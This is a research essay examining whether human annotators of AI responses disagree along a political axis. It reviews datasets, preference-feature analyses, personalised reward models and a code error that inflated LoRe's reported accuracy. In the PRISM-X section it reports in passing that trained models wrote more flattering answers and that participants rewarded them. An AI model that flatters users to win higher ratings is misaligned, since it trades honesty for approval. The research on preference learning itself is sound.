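| 90% and 10% | 0.36 | 0.13 | 43% |

An annotator pool with twice as many people on one side as on the other has almost as strong an axis as an evenly split pool. The axis shrinks substantially only when one side is nearly absent.

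Many annotator pools lean left, though not that far. *Voices in a Crowd* (2024) describes two pools. In one, 44.3 per cent of annotators were left-leaning and 26.7 per cent right-leaning. In the other, 46 per cent were Democrats and 21.2 per cent Republicans. In a Dutch pool described in *DpgMedia2019* (2019), nearly half placed themselves on the left and about 20 per cent on the right. Community Alignment's annotators reported the following positions.

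| Country | Right-leaning | Centrist | Left-leaning | No position given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 20% | 16% | 36% | 28% |
| France | 16% | 16% | 26% | 42% |
| India | 18% | 27% | 18% | 37% |
| Italy | 9% | 15% | 27% | 49% |
| United States | 17% | 25% | 33% | 26% |

Zhang and colleagues also selected subsets of annotators balanced on age, gender and ethnicity, but not on politics. The American subset still has 34 per cent of its annotators on the left and just under 15 per cent on the right.

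Scoring the five possible positions from −2 (very left-leaning) to +2 (very right-leaning) gives a rough idea of how much this lean matters. Among Americans who gave a position, the variance of these scores is 6 per cent lower than it would be if left and right were equally common and people's views were just as strong. In Italy it is 17 per cent lower. These reductions would lower a correlation of 0.30 to about 0.29 in the American pool and 0.26 in the Italian one.

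The people in the last column could matter more. They either preferred not to answer or said they did not think of themselves in terms of left and right. If all of them held views in the middle, including them would lower the variance by about 25 per cent in the American pool and 44 per cent in the Italian one. Some may have strong views they prefer to keep private, but researchers can't use them to check whether an axis is political because they didn't report a position.

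A politically lopsided pool of annotators also skews the average ratings. If most annotators are on the left, a left-leaning answer will get a higher average rating and therefore a higher item intercept in the factor model. The intercept may then mix political preference with answer quality. The preference still affects the results, but less of it appears on the left–right axis.

The annotators' education could strengthen the axis. In the United States, 77 per cent of Community Alignment's annotators had completed post-secondary education or had at least begun graduate study. Lauderdale and colleagues found that ideology explained about twice as much of the variation in opinions among politically knowledgeable Americans as among the rest. Better-educated annotators probably know more about politics, and the effect of that knowledge could outweigh the small effect of the pool's lean.

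PRISM's effect is harder to estimate because Kirk and colleagues did not ask about party or ideology. They recruited participants through Prolific, an online platform for paid research, and matched the British and American samples to census figures on age, gender and ethnicity. Of all participants, 51 per cent described themselves as non-religious and 59 per cent had a university degree. These figures make it plausible that the pool leaned left, but they don't establish it, especially since participants came from so many countries.

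### Annotators from many countries

An international pool of annotators can hold a wide range of political views and still produce a weak left–right axis, because the same two answers may divide left from right in one country and barely do so in another. About 42 per cent of PRISM's participants were born in the United States or the United Kingdom. Suppose political judgments correlate at 0.30 among them but at 0.15 among everyone else, because the answers fit other countries' political divisions less well. If average judgments are the same everywhere, the correlation across the whole pool is about 0.21. Political prompts would then have to make up 32 per cent of the mix for politics to be the leading dimension, up from 25 per cent with a correlation of 0.30 throughout.

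Differences between countries' averages could also create their own axis, as they do in the World Values Survey. Zhang and colleagues did not find this with their everyday prompts. Preferences were distributed similarly in all five countries, and the Inglehart–Welzel dimensions did not explain the differences between countries. They suspect this is because the prompts were not political. Questions about God or abortion separate countries much more than requests for travel tips do, even when the answers to those requests reflect different values.

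The language of the answers could also make countries appear to differ. Participants in the survey saw professional translations of the same answers. But when models wrote their own answers in Hindi, some models shifted towards traditional and survival values, while in French, Italian and Portuguese they mostly kept the lean they had in English. If researchers generate new answers in each language, annotators in different countries may judge different contrasts, and an apparent difference in their values could come partly from the answers.

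Fitting the axes separately for each country would avoid most of these problems, but it requires enough annotators on both the left and the right. Community Alignment has 531 annotators in Italy, of whom only about 47 said they leaned right. PRISM has 386 participants living in the United States and 340 in the United Kingdom, but no more than 86 in any other country. Only the American and British samples are large enough that a separate fit might be reliable.

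## What divides annotators most when they judge AI responses?

To find out what divides annotators, Movva and colleagues first describe in words how a dataset's responses differ, then measure how much each annotator cares about each difference. The reverse approach is to fit latent axes first and then try to name them. Movva and colleagues' method suits datasets in which people judge different prompts, because a feature such as bullet points can appear in answers on any subject.

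### From pairs of responses to a slope for each annotator

Movva and colleagues start from embeddings, lists of numbers (here 1,536 per text) that represent what a text means. For each pair of responses, they subtract one embedding from the other. The result contains information about how the two responses differ, but the individual numbers have no obvious meaning.

They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that compresses each list of differences into a few features and reconstructs the list from them. Each dataset gets its own autoencoder with 32 features, of which only about four are active for a typical pair. This limit encourages each feature to capture one specific contrast. A positive value means the first response has more of the feature, a negative value means the second has more, and zero means they don't differ on it.

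A language model names each feature by reading five pairs with large values for it and writing a short description. Another model reads 300 other pairs and judges which response fits the description better. Movva and colleagues keep the description only if those judgments correlate with the feature's values more than chance would explain. This left 23 features for PRISM and 31 for Community Alignment.

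The next step is a regression on the annotators' choices, fitted for one feature at a time:

log-odds of choosing response 1 = constant + slope × feature + length slope × difference in length

The log-odds are the gap in scores from the Bradley–Terry model, and each feature is rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. A positive slope means that annotators tend to choose the response with more of the feature. Up to this point everyone shares the same slope. To measure disagreement, Movva and colleagues give each annotator a slope of their own and assume that the slopes follow a bell curve:

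annotator's slope ~ Normal(average slope, spread²)

When a feature's average slope is 0, the spread of slopes across annotators shows whether they are indifferent to the feature or divided over it. A spread of 0 means nobody cares about it, while a spread of 1 means about half the annotators like it and half dislike it, many of them strongly. In terms of the factor model, each feature acts as an axis whose loadings come from the text, and an annotator's slope is their position on it.

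Movva and colleagues also tried principal component analysis in place of the autoencoder. Averaged over seven datasets, only 4.9 of 32 components received a description that passed the test, compared with 19.6 of the autoencoder's 32 features. These components are directions in which the texts differ, so axes of disagreement between people may not be as hard to interpret. But the low count is another reason to distrust a simple label on a leading axis.

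### What PRISM's annotators preferred

For PRISM, Movva and colleagues compared the response each participant rated highest with the one they rated lowest. The table shows how many percentage points each feature changed a response's chance of winning by, after accounting for length.

| What the response does | Change in win rate | Share of pairs that differ on it |
|---|---|---|
| Gives an informative answer instead of refusing or barely replying | +44 | 23% |
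| Gives substantive information about abortion | +11 | 4% |
| Keeps a neutral, formal tone and avoids partisan language | +9 | 10% |
| Discusses religion neutrally | +9 | 6% |
| Asserts definitive opinions | −8 | 22% |
| Declines to give personal opinions on controversial topics | −14 | 20% |

Several of these features concern political topics, but none of the 23 contrasts a liberal position with a conservative one. A response can give substantive information about abortion while favouring either side or neither, and people on both sides may prefer it to a refusal. Movva and colleagues interpret the last two rows, which look contradictory, as a preference for responses that engage with the subject and stay balanced.

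This is only weak evidence that PRISM lacks a left–right axis. Movva and colleagues fitted separate slopes for annotators only in Community Alignment, so the PRISM figures describe average preferences, not disagreements. For example, presenting both sides' arguments made no difference to the win rate on average, which could mean that participants didn't care, or that some wanted both sides and others wanted support for their own. With only 32 features, the autoencoder could also miss political slant, because a liberal answer about immigration and a liberal answer about abortion share little wording.

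### Lists, sustainability and spiritual reflection

In Community Alignment, where the spreads are available, formatting divides annotators most. These are the five features with the largest spread, followed by one of the two with the smallest.

| Feature of the response | Average slope | Spread between annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Prose instead of an itemised list | −0.37 | 0.42 |
| Prose without an outline or letter template | −0.25 | 0.22 |
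| Practical suggestions, without ethical, philosophical or systemic critique | +0.39 | 0.22 |
| Environmental sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 |
| Cultural or spiritual reflections instead of practical details | −0.26 | 0.21 |
| No discussion of food or cooking | +0.02 | 0.07 |

The gap between the first feature, prose versus lists, and the rest is larger when measured by variance, which is the square of the spread. Prose versus lists has about 3.6 times the variance of sustainability. When Movva and colleagues split the annotators into two random halves and estimated the spreads separately, the two rankings of the features correlated at 0.77, so the order is fairly stable.

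Most annotators lean the same way on all five leading features. Assuming that preferences follow a bell curve, Movva and colleagues estimate that 18 per cent of annotators prefer prose to lists. The same assumption implies that about 10 per cent favour responses that emphasise sustainability and 11 per cent favour spiritual reflections. The disagreement is therefore mostly between people who mildly dislike a feature and people who strongly dislike it, rather than between two political camps with opposite preferences.

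The average dislike of sustainability is also less political than it sounds. Mentioning it lowered a response's win rate by 34 points, but Movva and colleagues note that 75 per cent of the annotators were centrist or left-leaning. They think the main reason for the drop is that sustainability had little to do with the request. One user wanted ideas for an elegant outfit and got a recommendation to rent or buy second-hand. Another wanted help building a website and got advice about renewable energy for web hosting. How much such advice annoys people may still depend on their politics.

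Knowing an annotator's taste in formatting improves predictions only slightly. Movva and colleagues learned individual slopes for prose against lists from up to 16 conversations per person and tested them on the same person's other conversations. The area under the ROC curve rose by at most 1.1 per cent. They personalised only formatting because they worry that tailoring responses to people's politics could create echo chambers, so we can't compare this gain on test data with one for the value-laden features.

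Two choices in the analysis could also affect the ranking. Movva and colleagues removed non-English conversations, which presumably excluded many of the French, Italian and Brazilian annotators' judgments. They also used the same length slope for everyone, so disagreement over whether longer answers are better would not appear in the table as a separate feature.

### Which differences follow annotators' politics?

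Community Alignment's annotators reported their politics, so Movva and colleagues could test whether a feature's slope differed between political groups. It did for five of the 31 features: spiritual reflection, sustainability, community and social relationships, technology-based solutions, and food. The evidence was strongest for spiritual reflection, then sustainability, both among the five most divisive features overall. So politics is somewhat connected to how people judge answers to everyday requests.

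Annotators disagreed most about whether responses should use prose or lists. This preference differed by age, education and gender, but not detectably by politics. The preference that sounds most conservative, for traditional, cautious choices that respect authority, differed by country but not detectably by politics either.

These tests show whether a political difference exists, not how large it is. Food passed the test, but its spread of 0.07 was among the smallest of all the features, so the political difference must be tiny. The regressions also have no term for the individual annotator, so they treat 200 judgments by one person like single judgments by 200 people. This makes group differences look more certain than they are. Movva and colleagues don't report which political group liked which feature, so we can't tell whether the five differences form a left–right pattern.

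### Causes of disagreement about ordinary requests

An older study, *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), suggests that style also matters in datasets other than Community Alignment. It examined two datasets in which several people judged the same pair of responses, mostly to requests from real chatbot users. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. Annotators preferred different responses in 39 per cent of the MultiPref pairs and 24 per cent of the HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving aside pairs where no one had more than a slight preference.

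The researchers read samples of these disagreements and sorted the causes into ten categories. The table lists the main categories other than refusals. The percentages can add up to more than 100 because one disagreement may have several causes.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
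| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Aesthetic taste, for example in poems | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |

None of the ten categories covers political or moral values. Some political disagreement may be included in the refusals, which the researchers counted separately. In one example, a user asks why Latinos are privileged, and the annotators disagree about which of two ways of rejecting the premise is better. But if left–right disagreement had been common in these datasets, the researchers would probably have needed a category for it.

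The percentages are rough, since the team built its categories from 100 disagreements per dataset and then labelled only 50 more from each to check whether three team members applied them consistently. Their agreement was moderate, with a kappa just under 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

A common cause of disagreement doesn't have to produce a latent axis, because the same person might want long answers when they have time and short ones when they are busy. Zhang, Wang and colleagues did not test whether the same people kept preferring the longer response. For format, the slopes in Community Alignment are evidence of this kind of consistency, because they vary widely between people, which happens only if individuals are consistent across their own judgments.

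### Age and politics in HUMAINE

HUMAINE allows a more direct comparison of politics with other characteristics, because Petrova and colleagues recruited participants by age, ethnicity and political affiliation. The 23,404 participants compared 28 models. The researchers gave every model an overall skill score and adjusted it for each group of participants. They estimated the adjustments for all three characteristics together, so a difference between young and old that only reflected their politics should mostly appear in the political adjustments.

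They then ranked the models separately for each group and calculated how far, on average, a model's rank in a group was from its overall rank.

| Characteristic | Average shift in a model's rank |
|---|---|
| Age | 2.8 places |
| Political affiliation | 1.5 places |
| Ethnicity | 1.3 places |

If a group's ranking of the 28 models were unrelated to the overall ranking, the average shift would be about 9.3 places. All three shifts are well below that, but age clearly shifts the ranking more than politics does. For example, a model from the French company Mistral ranked second among British participants aged 18 to 34 and tenth among those aged 55 and over.

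All three authors work for Prolific, which they used to recruit the participants. Prolific sells access to people with known demographic characteristics, so it benefits if those characteristics are found to matter. This is a reason for some caution about the size of the shifts, though Prolific has no obvious reason to want age to matter more than politics.

However, shifts in rank compare the average preferences of groups that the researchers defined in advance, so they can miss latent axes that divide people within those groups. If half of every age group and every party liked lists and the other half liked prose, there would be a strong formatting axis but no shift in rank. Small changes can also alter ranks where models are close together, and many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable.

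The design also gave political differences little chance to matter. Participants chose their own topics, most often health and sport, and compared the models' ordinary answers. A conservative and a liberal have little reason to disagree about which of two explanations of a knee injury is better. Young and old participants may have asked about different things, in which case some of the age effect would come from the prompts.

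Petrova and colleagues used factor analysis in a pilot study. They asked 514 Americans to do six everyday tasks, such as planning meals or a trip to Europe, each with a different model, and to rate the experience on 30 scales. Four factors had eigenvalues above 1, and none was political. Most of the ratings were positively correlated. For example, people who thought a model reasoned well also tended to think it did the task well. But the tasks were not political, and the ratings reflected differences between models as well as between people. The pilot is therefore better evidence of what people mean by a good chatbot than of what divides them.

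### Disagreement about safety

Judgments of safety seem more likely to be political than judgments of travel tips. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) provides a useful set of safety ratings for conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. In the smaller of its two parts, every rater judged all 350 conversations. The team removed 19 raters for careless work, leaving 104, all in the United States. Because the table of ratings is complete, researchers can apply principal component analysis to it directly.

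Many of the conversations are also about contested subjects, with about 22 per cent concerning race, 14 per cent politics and 10 per cent gender. Aroyo and colleagues recorded the raters' race, gender and age but not their politics, so nobody could check whether an axis derived from this table matches their ideology.

The leading axis of disagreement might well be strictness. Raters answered 16 questions about possible harms, and a single "yes" was enough to classify a conversation as unsafe. A rater who says "yes" readily will therefore call far more conversations unsafe than one who hesitates, whatever the subject. Safety experts disagreed with the raters' majority on 34 per cent of the conversations, and in nearly all of those the experts were stricter. Principal component analysis would turn these differences into an axis unless the analyst first subtracted each rater's average.

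In DICES, *GRASP* (2023) finds systematic disagreement along demographic lines, and *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) finds that the effects of race, gender and age depend on each other and on how harmful the conversation is. But *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports that demographics predict the DICES ratings only weakly. These findings are compatible because differences between groups can be systematic and still be small compared with the differences within each group.

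*Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) measures how much raters' demographics and culture explain differences in their strictness across eight datasets, including PRISM and the larger part of DICES. Its basic model gives each rater one number for general strictness and each item one number for how unsafe it seems. Adding the raters' age, gender and, where available, ethnicity reduced the unexplained variance in strictness by 5.25 per cent on average. Adding their cultural zone, a group of countries with similar values and history on the Inglehart–Welzel map, reduced it by 5.08 per cent. In each case, about 95 per cent of the variation in strictness remained among people with the same demographics or from the same zone.

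The analysis did not include politics, which might have explained more. It also measures how strict people are in general, not which content they object to. The model would treat two equally strict raters as identical even if one objected to jokes about religion and the other to jokes about immigrants.

In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) fit a separate model for each rater, which uses a list of 483 content concepts, such as ammunition, to predict whether that rater will call a text unsafe. Like the individual slopes of Movva and colleagues, these models describe everyone with the same features, so raters can be compared. Applied to DICES, they show differences in priorities between demographic groups, as well as places where raters misread the instructions or where the safety policy was unclear.

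Misread instructions can create an axis that has nothing to do with values. DICES asked raters to assess the chatbot's last reply. Suppose a third of them judged the whole exchange instead, including the user's attempts at provocation. Those raters would consistently call conversations unsafe when the user was offensive and the chatbot was polite. A factor analysis would place them together at one end of an axis, which a researcher might easily name "sensitivity to offence".

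### Could several small differences add up to one political axis?

Movva and colleagues measure the spread of one feature at a time, so they could miss a political axis. Perhaps the annotators who dislike advice about sustainability are the same people who like spiritual reflections and traditional choices. Several modest spreads would then be parts of one large disagreement, much as many correlated answers make up the left–right axis in opinion surveys.

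The published spreads limit how large such an axis could be in Community Alignment. If the features occur independently of each other, each one contributes the square of its spread to the disagreement, which is 0.18 for prose against lists. For an axis that combines k features with the same spread, whose slopes correlate at r, the formula for a block of prompts applies again:

contribution = spread² × [1 + (k − 1)r]

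The table shows this reasoning applied to two cases. The first uses the five features that differ by politics. Movva and colleagues give the spreads of three of these, and the other two must have spreads of at most about 0.21 because they are outside the top five. The second case is hypothetical. In it, 20 features (most of the total) share a political pattern and have a middling spread of 0.14.

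| Features on the political axis | Correlation between slopes | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| The five that differ by politics | 1.00 | at most 0.19 |
| The five that differ by politics | 0.30 | at most 0.09 |
| Twenty, each with a spread of 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Twenty, each with a spread of 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.18 |

Even if annotators' slopes on the five features were perfectly correlated, the political axis would contribute only about as much as the preference for prose over lists. Formatting may also combine with related features. If slopes on the two prose features were perfectly correlated, their joint axis would contribute 0.22.

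The case with 20 features is more plausible, but it requires a correlation of 0.42. In the survey that Lauderdale and colleagues reanalysed, Americans' stable opinions on different policies typically correlated at no more than about 0.25. For politics to dominate, preferences about travel tips and wedding toasts would have to be more politically coherent than opinions about taxes and abortion. I therefore expect formatting to divide annotators more than politics does in these data, though it is quite possible that politics comes second.

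That conclusion applies only to Community Alignment's mostly non-political prompts, and it depends on how well the 31 features describe the responses. The features achieve about 70 per cent of a full reward model's improvement over chance in predicting choices, so they miss some of what annotators respond to. Correlating the annotators' slopes across features would test the conclusion directly, but Movva and colleagues report only the spread of slopes for each feature.

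Evidence from more political material is not clear-cut either. *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues, 2024) examines how Americans of known political affiliation judged the offensiveness of 2,338 YouTube comments on videos from CNN, Fox News and MSNBC. If the raters formed two camps by party, members of each party should agree with each other much more than with everyone else. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, Democrats agreed with each other at 0.18 and with other raters at 0.15. Republicans agreed with each other at 0.14 and with other raters at 0.15.

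One comment attacked Democrats by suggesting that they would soon count abortions as covid deaths. 78 per cent of Republicans found it offensive, compared with 66 per cent of Democrats. Pandita and colleagues studied comments written by people, not AI responses, and measured overall agreement without fitting any axes. Offensiveness is also an imperfect guide to political slant, because people can find an insult offensive even when they share the politics behind it.

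## Do models fitted to each annotator find a political axis?

Movva and colleagues' list of features could have missed a political axis. Low-rank reward models learn their axes directly from annotators' choices, so they could in principle find a left–right axis even if no one had thought to describe one.

### A reward formula with weights for each annotator

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, fitted a model of this kind to PRISM and two other datasets. LoRe, short for low-rank reward modelling, starts from an existing reward model, which turns each prompt and response into an embedding of 4,096 numbers. An annotator's reward for the response is then:

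reward = embedding × shared basis × annotator's weights

The shared basis is a table with 4,096 rows and a small number of columns, K. Multiplying the embedding by the basis gives K scores, which are the same for every annotator. Each annotator has K weights, which determine how much each score counts toward that annotator's reward. The rewards go into the Bradley–Terry model, and the software searches for the basis and weights that make the recorded choices most likely.

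Suppose K is 2, the first score measures how clear a response is, and the second measures how far it leans left. Two answers about immigration are equally clear but lean opposite ways, so they score (1, 1) and (1, −1). A liberal with weights of (1, 1) gives them rewards of 2 and 0 and picks the first 88 per cent of the time. A conservative with weights of (1, −1) gives them 0 and 2 and picks the first 12 per cent of the time. The second column is then a left–right axis, and an annotator's second weight is their position on it.

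LoRe couldn't represent this conservative with these two columns, because its weights must be zero or more and add up to 1. It would need another column for right-leaning answers.

### Separating shared and personal preferences

Eldagla and colleagues allow negative weights and split each annotator's weights into two parts:

annotator's weights = shared weights + annotator's deviation

They call this Reward Basis Decomposition. Multiplying the basis by the shared weights gives the population direction, which scores responses the same way for everyone. In the example, the shared weights are (1, 0), and the deviations are (0, 1) for the liberal and (0, −1) for the conservative. The population direction measures only clarity, so it predicts their choices between the two immigration answers no better than chance. If annotators differ along shared axes, setting all the deviations to zero should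 worsen predictions on test data.

Eldagla and colleagues tested this on 200 Community Alignment annotators. Each annotator had at least 50 usable pairs of English responses, and the median was 225. They tried values of K from 1 to 20 and repeated each fit from five random starts. The table shows test accuracy for K of 5 or more.

| Model | Correct choices on test data |
|---|---|
| Base reward model, with no further training | 64.0% |
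| LoRe | 60.8% |
| Reward Basis Decomposition | 67.0% |

The improvement of 3.0 percentage points over the base model came entirely from the population direction. The deviations changed accuracy by −0.07 ± 0.19 points, so they had no detectable effect. LoRe did worse than the base model because it memorised its training data, where it got 99.5 per cent of choices right.

The fitting procedure penalises large deviations, which could have suppressed real differences. But removing that penalty didn't help, and neither did looking only at annotators with at least 200 or 250 pairs.

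Eldagla and colleagues also tested whether the model could adapt to new people. They learned the basis and shared weights from 140 annotators, then fitted only a deviation for each of the other 60.

| Pairs from each new annotator | Population direction alone | With a personal deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% |

Adapting to the new annotators never improved the average, and with few pairs the deviations mostly fitted noise. The population direction worked about as well for them as for the annotators it was trained on.

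Eldagla and colleagues used 1,029 participants from PRISM, with a median of only 15 test pairs each. The population direction predicted 63.3 per cent of choices, compared with 59.0 per cent for the base model. A direction fitted to one participant predicted that person's choices about as well as a direction fitted to someone else did.

### A formatting error in earlier results

Bose and colleagues had reported much better results. On PRISM, LoRe predicted 71.0 per cent of choices, compared with 62.5 per cent for a single reward model for everyone. LoRe did equally well for new participants, although it had fewer than four examples from each. If correct, these results would be strong evidence that people differ along a few shared axes.

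However, Eldagla and colleagues found an error in the code released with LoRe. The code stored each chosen response as ordinary text and each rejected response as a list, which added brackets and quotation marks to the rejected ones. A model could therefore identify the chosen response from the punctuation alone, even in the test data. LoRe's accuracy was about 98 per cent with this error, but fell to about 59 per cent, the same as the base model's, once both responses had the same format. Eldagla and colleagues write that, according to private correspondence with LoRe's developers, the error also affected the published figures.

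The error had also made every column of the basis converge on the direction that detected the punctuation, so LoRe's leading axis was an artifact of the error.

Bose and colleagues also tested LoRe on 40 paid workers who compared summaries of Reddit posts. With 150 training examples from each worker used to learn the basis, it predicted 66.5 per cent of choices, against 63.7 per cent for a shared model. It is unclear whether the formatting error affected this test. If it didn't, the result suggests that low-rank models can recover some personal differences, though choices between summaries seem unlikely to depend much on politics.

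### Could the method have found a political axis?

A null result is informative only if the method would have found an axis had one existed. To test this, Eldagla and colleagues created 60 artificial annotators with known likes and dislikes. At least two of them had opposite preferences on 37 per cent of response pairs. On one split of these data, a single shared direction predicted 52 per cent of choices, and directions fitted to each annotator predicted 91 per cent.

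They also removed any existing preference along one direction in the embedding space of the PRISM data and added an artificial one, with opposite signs for two groups of participants. This resembles a political axis with two opposing sides. Accuracy on test data rose from 54 to 83 per cent, with only 15 pairs per person, so PRISM contains enough judgments to reveal a division if it is strong enough.

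But the weakest planted signal they report was very strong. It was present in every pair and was half as long as the typical difference between two real responses. If real differences were spread evenly over the 4,096 dimensions, each dimension would have about 1/64 of the total length, and the planted signal would be about 32 times as long. Real differences are not spread evenly, but political slant is unlikely to make up half of the difference between two typical answers, and it would be absent from most everyday prompts.

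### Weak axes and scarce data

The method also seems to miss a real difference between annotators. Movva and colleagues slightly improved predictions on the Community Alignment dataset by personalising the preference for prose over lists, but Eldagla and colleagues found no gain from personal deviations in the same dataset.

To estimate how large a gain to expect, suppose the population direction's predicted log-odds are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, which corresponds to an accuracy of 67 per cent. If we also knew each annotator's exact slope on an independent feature, accuracy would rise by roughly the following amounts.

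| Feature | Spread of slopes | Expected gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Prose instead of lists | 0.42 | 1.1 points |
| Environmental sustainability | 0.22 | 0.3 points |

The expected gain for prose is almost six times the uncertainty of 0.19 points, so an efficient method should have detected most of it. The expected gain for sustainability is barely larger than the uncertainty, so a political axis of that strength could easily have been missed.

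Movva and colleagues probably had more success because they gave their model a named feature and had to estimate only one slope per annotator. Reward Basis Decomposition must first find the relevant direction among 4,096 dimensions, using the choices of only 200 people.

Adding annotators might help more than collecting more judgments from each one. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) gives a limit on the gap between a personalised model's error on its training data and its error in general. If the number of annotators is fixed, more judgments from each can't reduce that limit to zero. In the paper's experiments, personalising also helped more when there were more annotators and when they disagreed more. So Community Alignment's 200 annotators may have been too few to learn the shared axes, even with hundreds of judgments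 each.

PRISM has more people but much less information about each. *Drift* (2025) rejects building a reliable personal reward model from it, because no participant contributed more than 50 judgments. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) also identifies 44 cases in PRISM where a participant gave two identical answers to the same prompt scores 15 to 90 points apart. These cases were selected for their inconsistency, so we can't use them to judge how common it is, but random changes of this kind make a person's position harder to estimate.

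All of Eldagla and colleagues' results also depend on embeddings from one reward model, trained to score responses in general. The embeddings may contain little information about political slant if slant rarely affected those scores. The formula assumes that each preference has the same direction for all topics. If left-leaning and right-leaning answers differ in one direction on abortion and in an unrelated direction on taxes, a small basis might not capture the political axis.

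### None of the tested concepts is political

Eldagla and colleagues tried to interpret the population direction by comparing it with directions for 11 concepts: confidence, helpfulness, fluency, diversity, formatting, repetition, factuality, sycophancy, safety, values and creativity. For each concept, a language model wrote pairs of responses that differed mainly in that concept. The concept's direction was the average difference between the embeddings of the two responses in each pair.

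The closest of these to politics is "values", but its direction was almost identical to that of "safety" (cosine similarity 0.98, where 1 means the same direction). The "values" direction matched the population direction no better than a random direction might. The best matches were confidence, helpfulness and fluency, but even these were weak, with cosines below 0.08.

The researchers made these comparisons only for the population direction, not the deviations. Adding a political concept would therefore have shown whether annotators as a whole preferred left- or right-leaning answers, not whether they disagreed about them. The paper recommends finding the main axes of disagreement by applying a method closely related to principal component analysis to the deviations and then rotating the result. But if the deviations don't improve predictions, there is little reason to interpret those axes.

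Concept directions can also depend on which language model writes the examples. Eldagla and colleagues gave two models the same instructions for six concepts. The two models' directions for each concept had an average cosine of 0.67, and their directions for repetition were partly opposed. A match with "left-leaning" would be more convincing if it held for examples from several models, and even more convincing if annotators' positions matched their self-reported politics.

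### Axes of comparisons instead of people

Two other methods produce lists of preference dimensions that look like answers to the question, but neither measures how people differ.

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced Decomposed Reward Models in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*. For each comparison, they subtract the rejected response's embedding from the preferred one's, then apply principal component analysis to the differences. They report components related to helpfulness, safety and humour. The analysis treats each comparison separately, so it ignores which choices came from the same annotator.

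Suppose the two answers in every pair differ by 2 units in political slant, and half the choices go to the left-leaning answer. If left-leaning choices count as +2 and right-leaning choices as −2, the variance along this direction is 4. This is true both when liberals always choose the left-leaning answer and conservatives the right-leaning one, and when everyone chooses at random with equal odds, but there is a political axis between people only in the first case.

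The largest component can describe something on which people mostly agree. Suppose the same answers also differ by 6 units in length, and annotators choose the longer one 90 per cent of the time. The variance along the length direction is then 13, more than three times the variance for slant, because the answers differ so much in length. Length would still be the largest component if the few choices of shorter answers were random mistakes.

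Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, asked GPT-4o to suggest why the person had preferred the winning response in each of 18,319 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare language models. They grouped the 4,469 distinct reasons into categories and kept the 21 that appeared in at least 1 per cent of comparisons. Clarity was the most common, at 48 per cent, followed by thoroughness at 39 per cent and accuracy at 29 per cent.

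The paper describes these 21 categories as capturing more than 89 per cent of "preference variation across individuals", but that figure is the share of distinct reasons that fall into the categories. If almost everyone wants clarity, for example, it explains many choices but little disagreement. GPT-4o also had to infer the reasons from the responses, since the people who made the choices hadn't given any. It could have described a conservative's rejection of a left-leaning answer as a preference for accuracy.

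Vodrahalli and colleagues checked the reasons with 50 people, who chose "other reason(s)" only 8 per cent of the time. Because these people were explaining someone else's choice, the check shows that the reasons were plausible, but not that they were the original chooser's own. It also couldn't show whether the same person kept choosing for the same reason.

### Does personalisation work in other studies?

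PRISM-X provides the most direct evidence from real people. Kirk and colleagues used the original PRISM data to train one model on everyone's preferences together and another that also learned a personal profile for each participant. As in LoRe, each profile was a weighted combination of shared components, but it was added to the chatbot's input instead of a reward formula. Two years later, 530 participants talked to both models without knowing which was which. They also talked to the base model without this training and to a model that was given a written description of them.

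| Model | Chosen as best first response | Rating compared with the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Personal profile | 31.8% | +5.8 points out of 100 |
| Trained on everyone together | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Base model | 22.0% | – |
| Written description | 17.7% | −3.6 |

About three quarters of the improvement in ratings came from training on everyone's preferences together. The personal profile added a statistically significant 1.5 points or so, but the two trained models didn't differ significantly in how often participants ranked them first after a full conversation. This is some evidence that PRISM contains stable personal preferences that Reward Basis Decomposition failed to find. In addition, 92 per cent of participants agreed that the statement they had written in 2023 still described what they wanted from AI.

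The small gain may have causes other than politics. If the profiles had mainly captured politics, the personalised model should have had a larger advantage in conversations about controversial subjects. Kirk and colleagues found no significant differences in the models' advantages between types of conversation, although with a gain of only 1.5 points, any difference would be hard to detect. The trained models also wrote longer, more flattering and more specific answers, and participants tended to reward all three.

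Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) also use weighted combinations of shared rewards in *One Adapts to Any*. Their method learns starting weights that can be quickly adapted to each person using a few examples. They report consistently better results than earlier methods, but this doesn't establish that the personal weights predict better than the shared starting weights. Showing that people differ along stable axes would require that improvement.

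Some of the apparent success of personalisation comes from simulated people. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) uses PRISM's participant profiles, but GPT-4o plays the participants and makes the choices. A political axis in such data could just reflect how GPT-4o portrays people with certain backgrounds. In PRISM-X, GPT-4o identified a participant's favourite model only 40 per cent of the time, even after reading their actual conversations, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. Participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on the favourite 69 per cent of the time.

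### Do fitted positions match ideology?

Only one study appears to have compared anything fitted to individual PRISM participants with politics. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, estimated how each of 1,394 participants converts a shared reward into a score from 0 to 100:

score = slope × shared reward + offset

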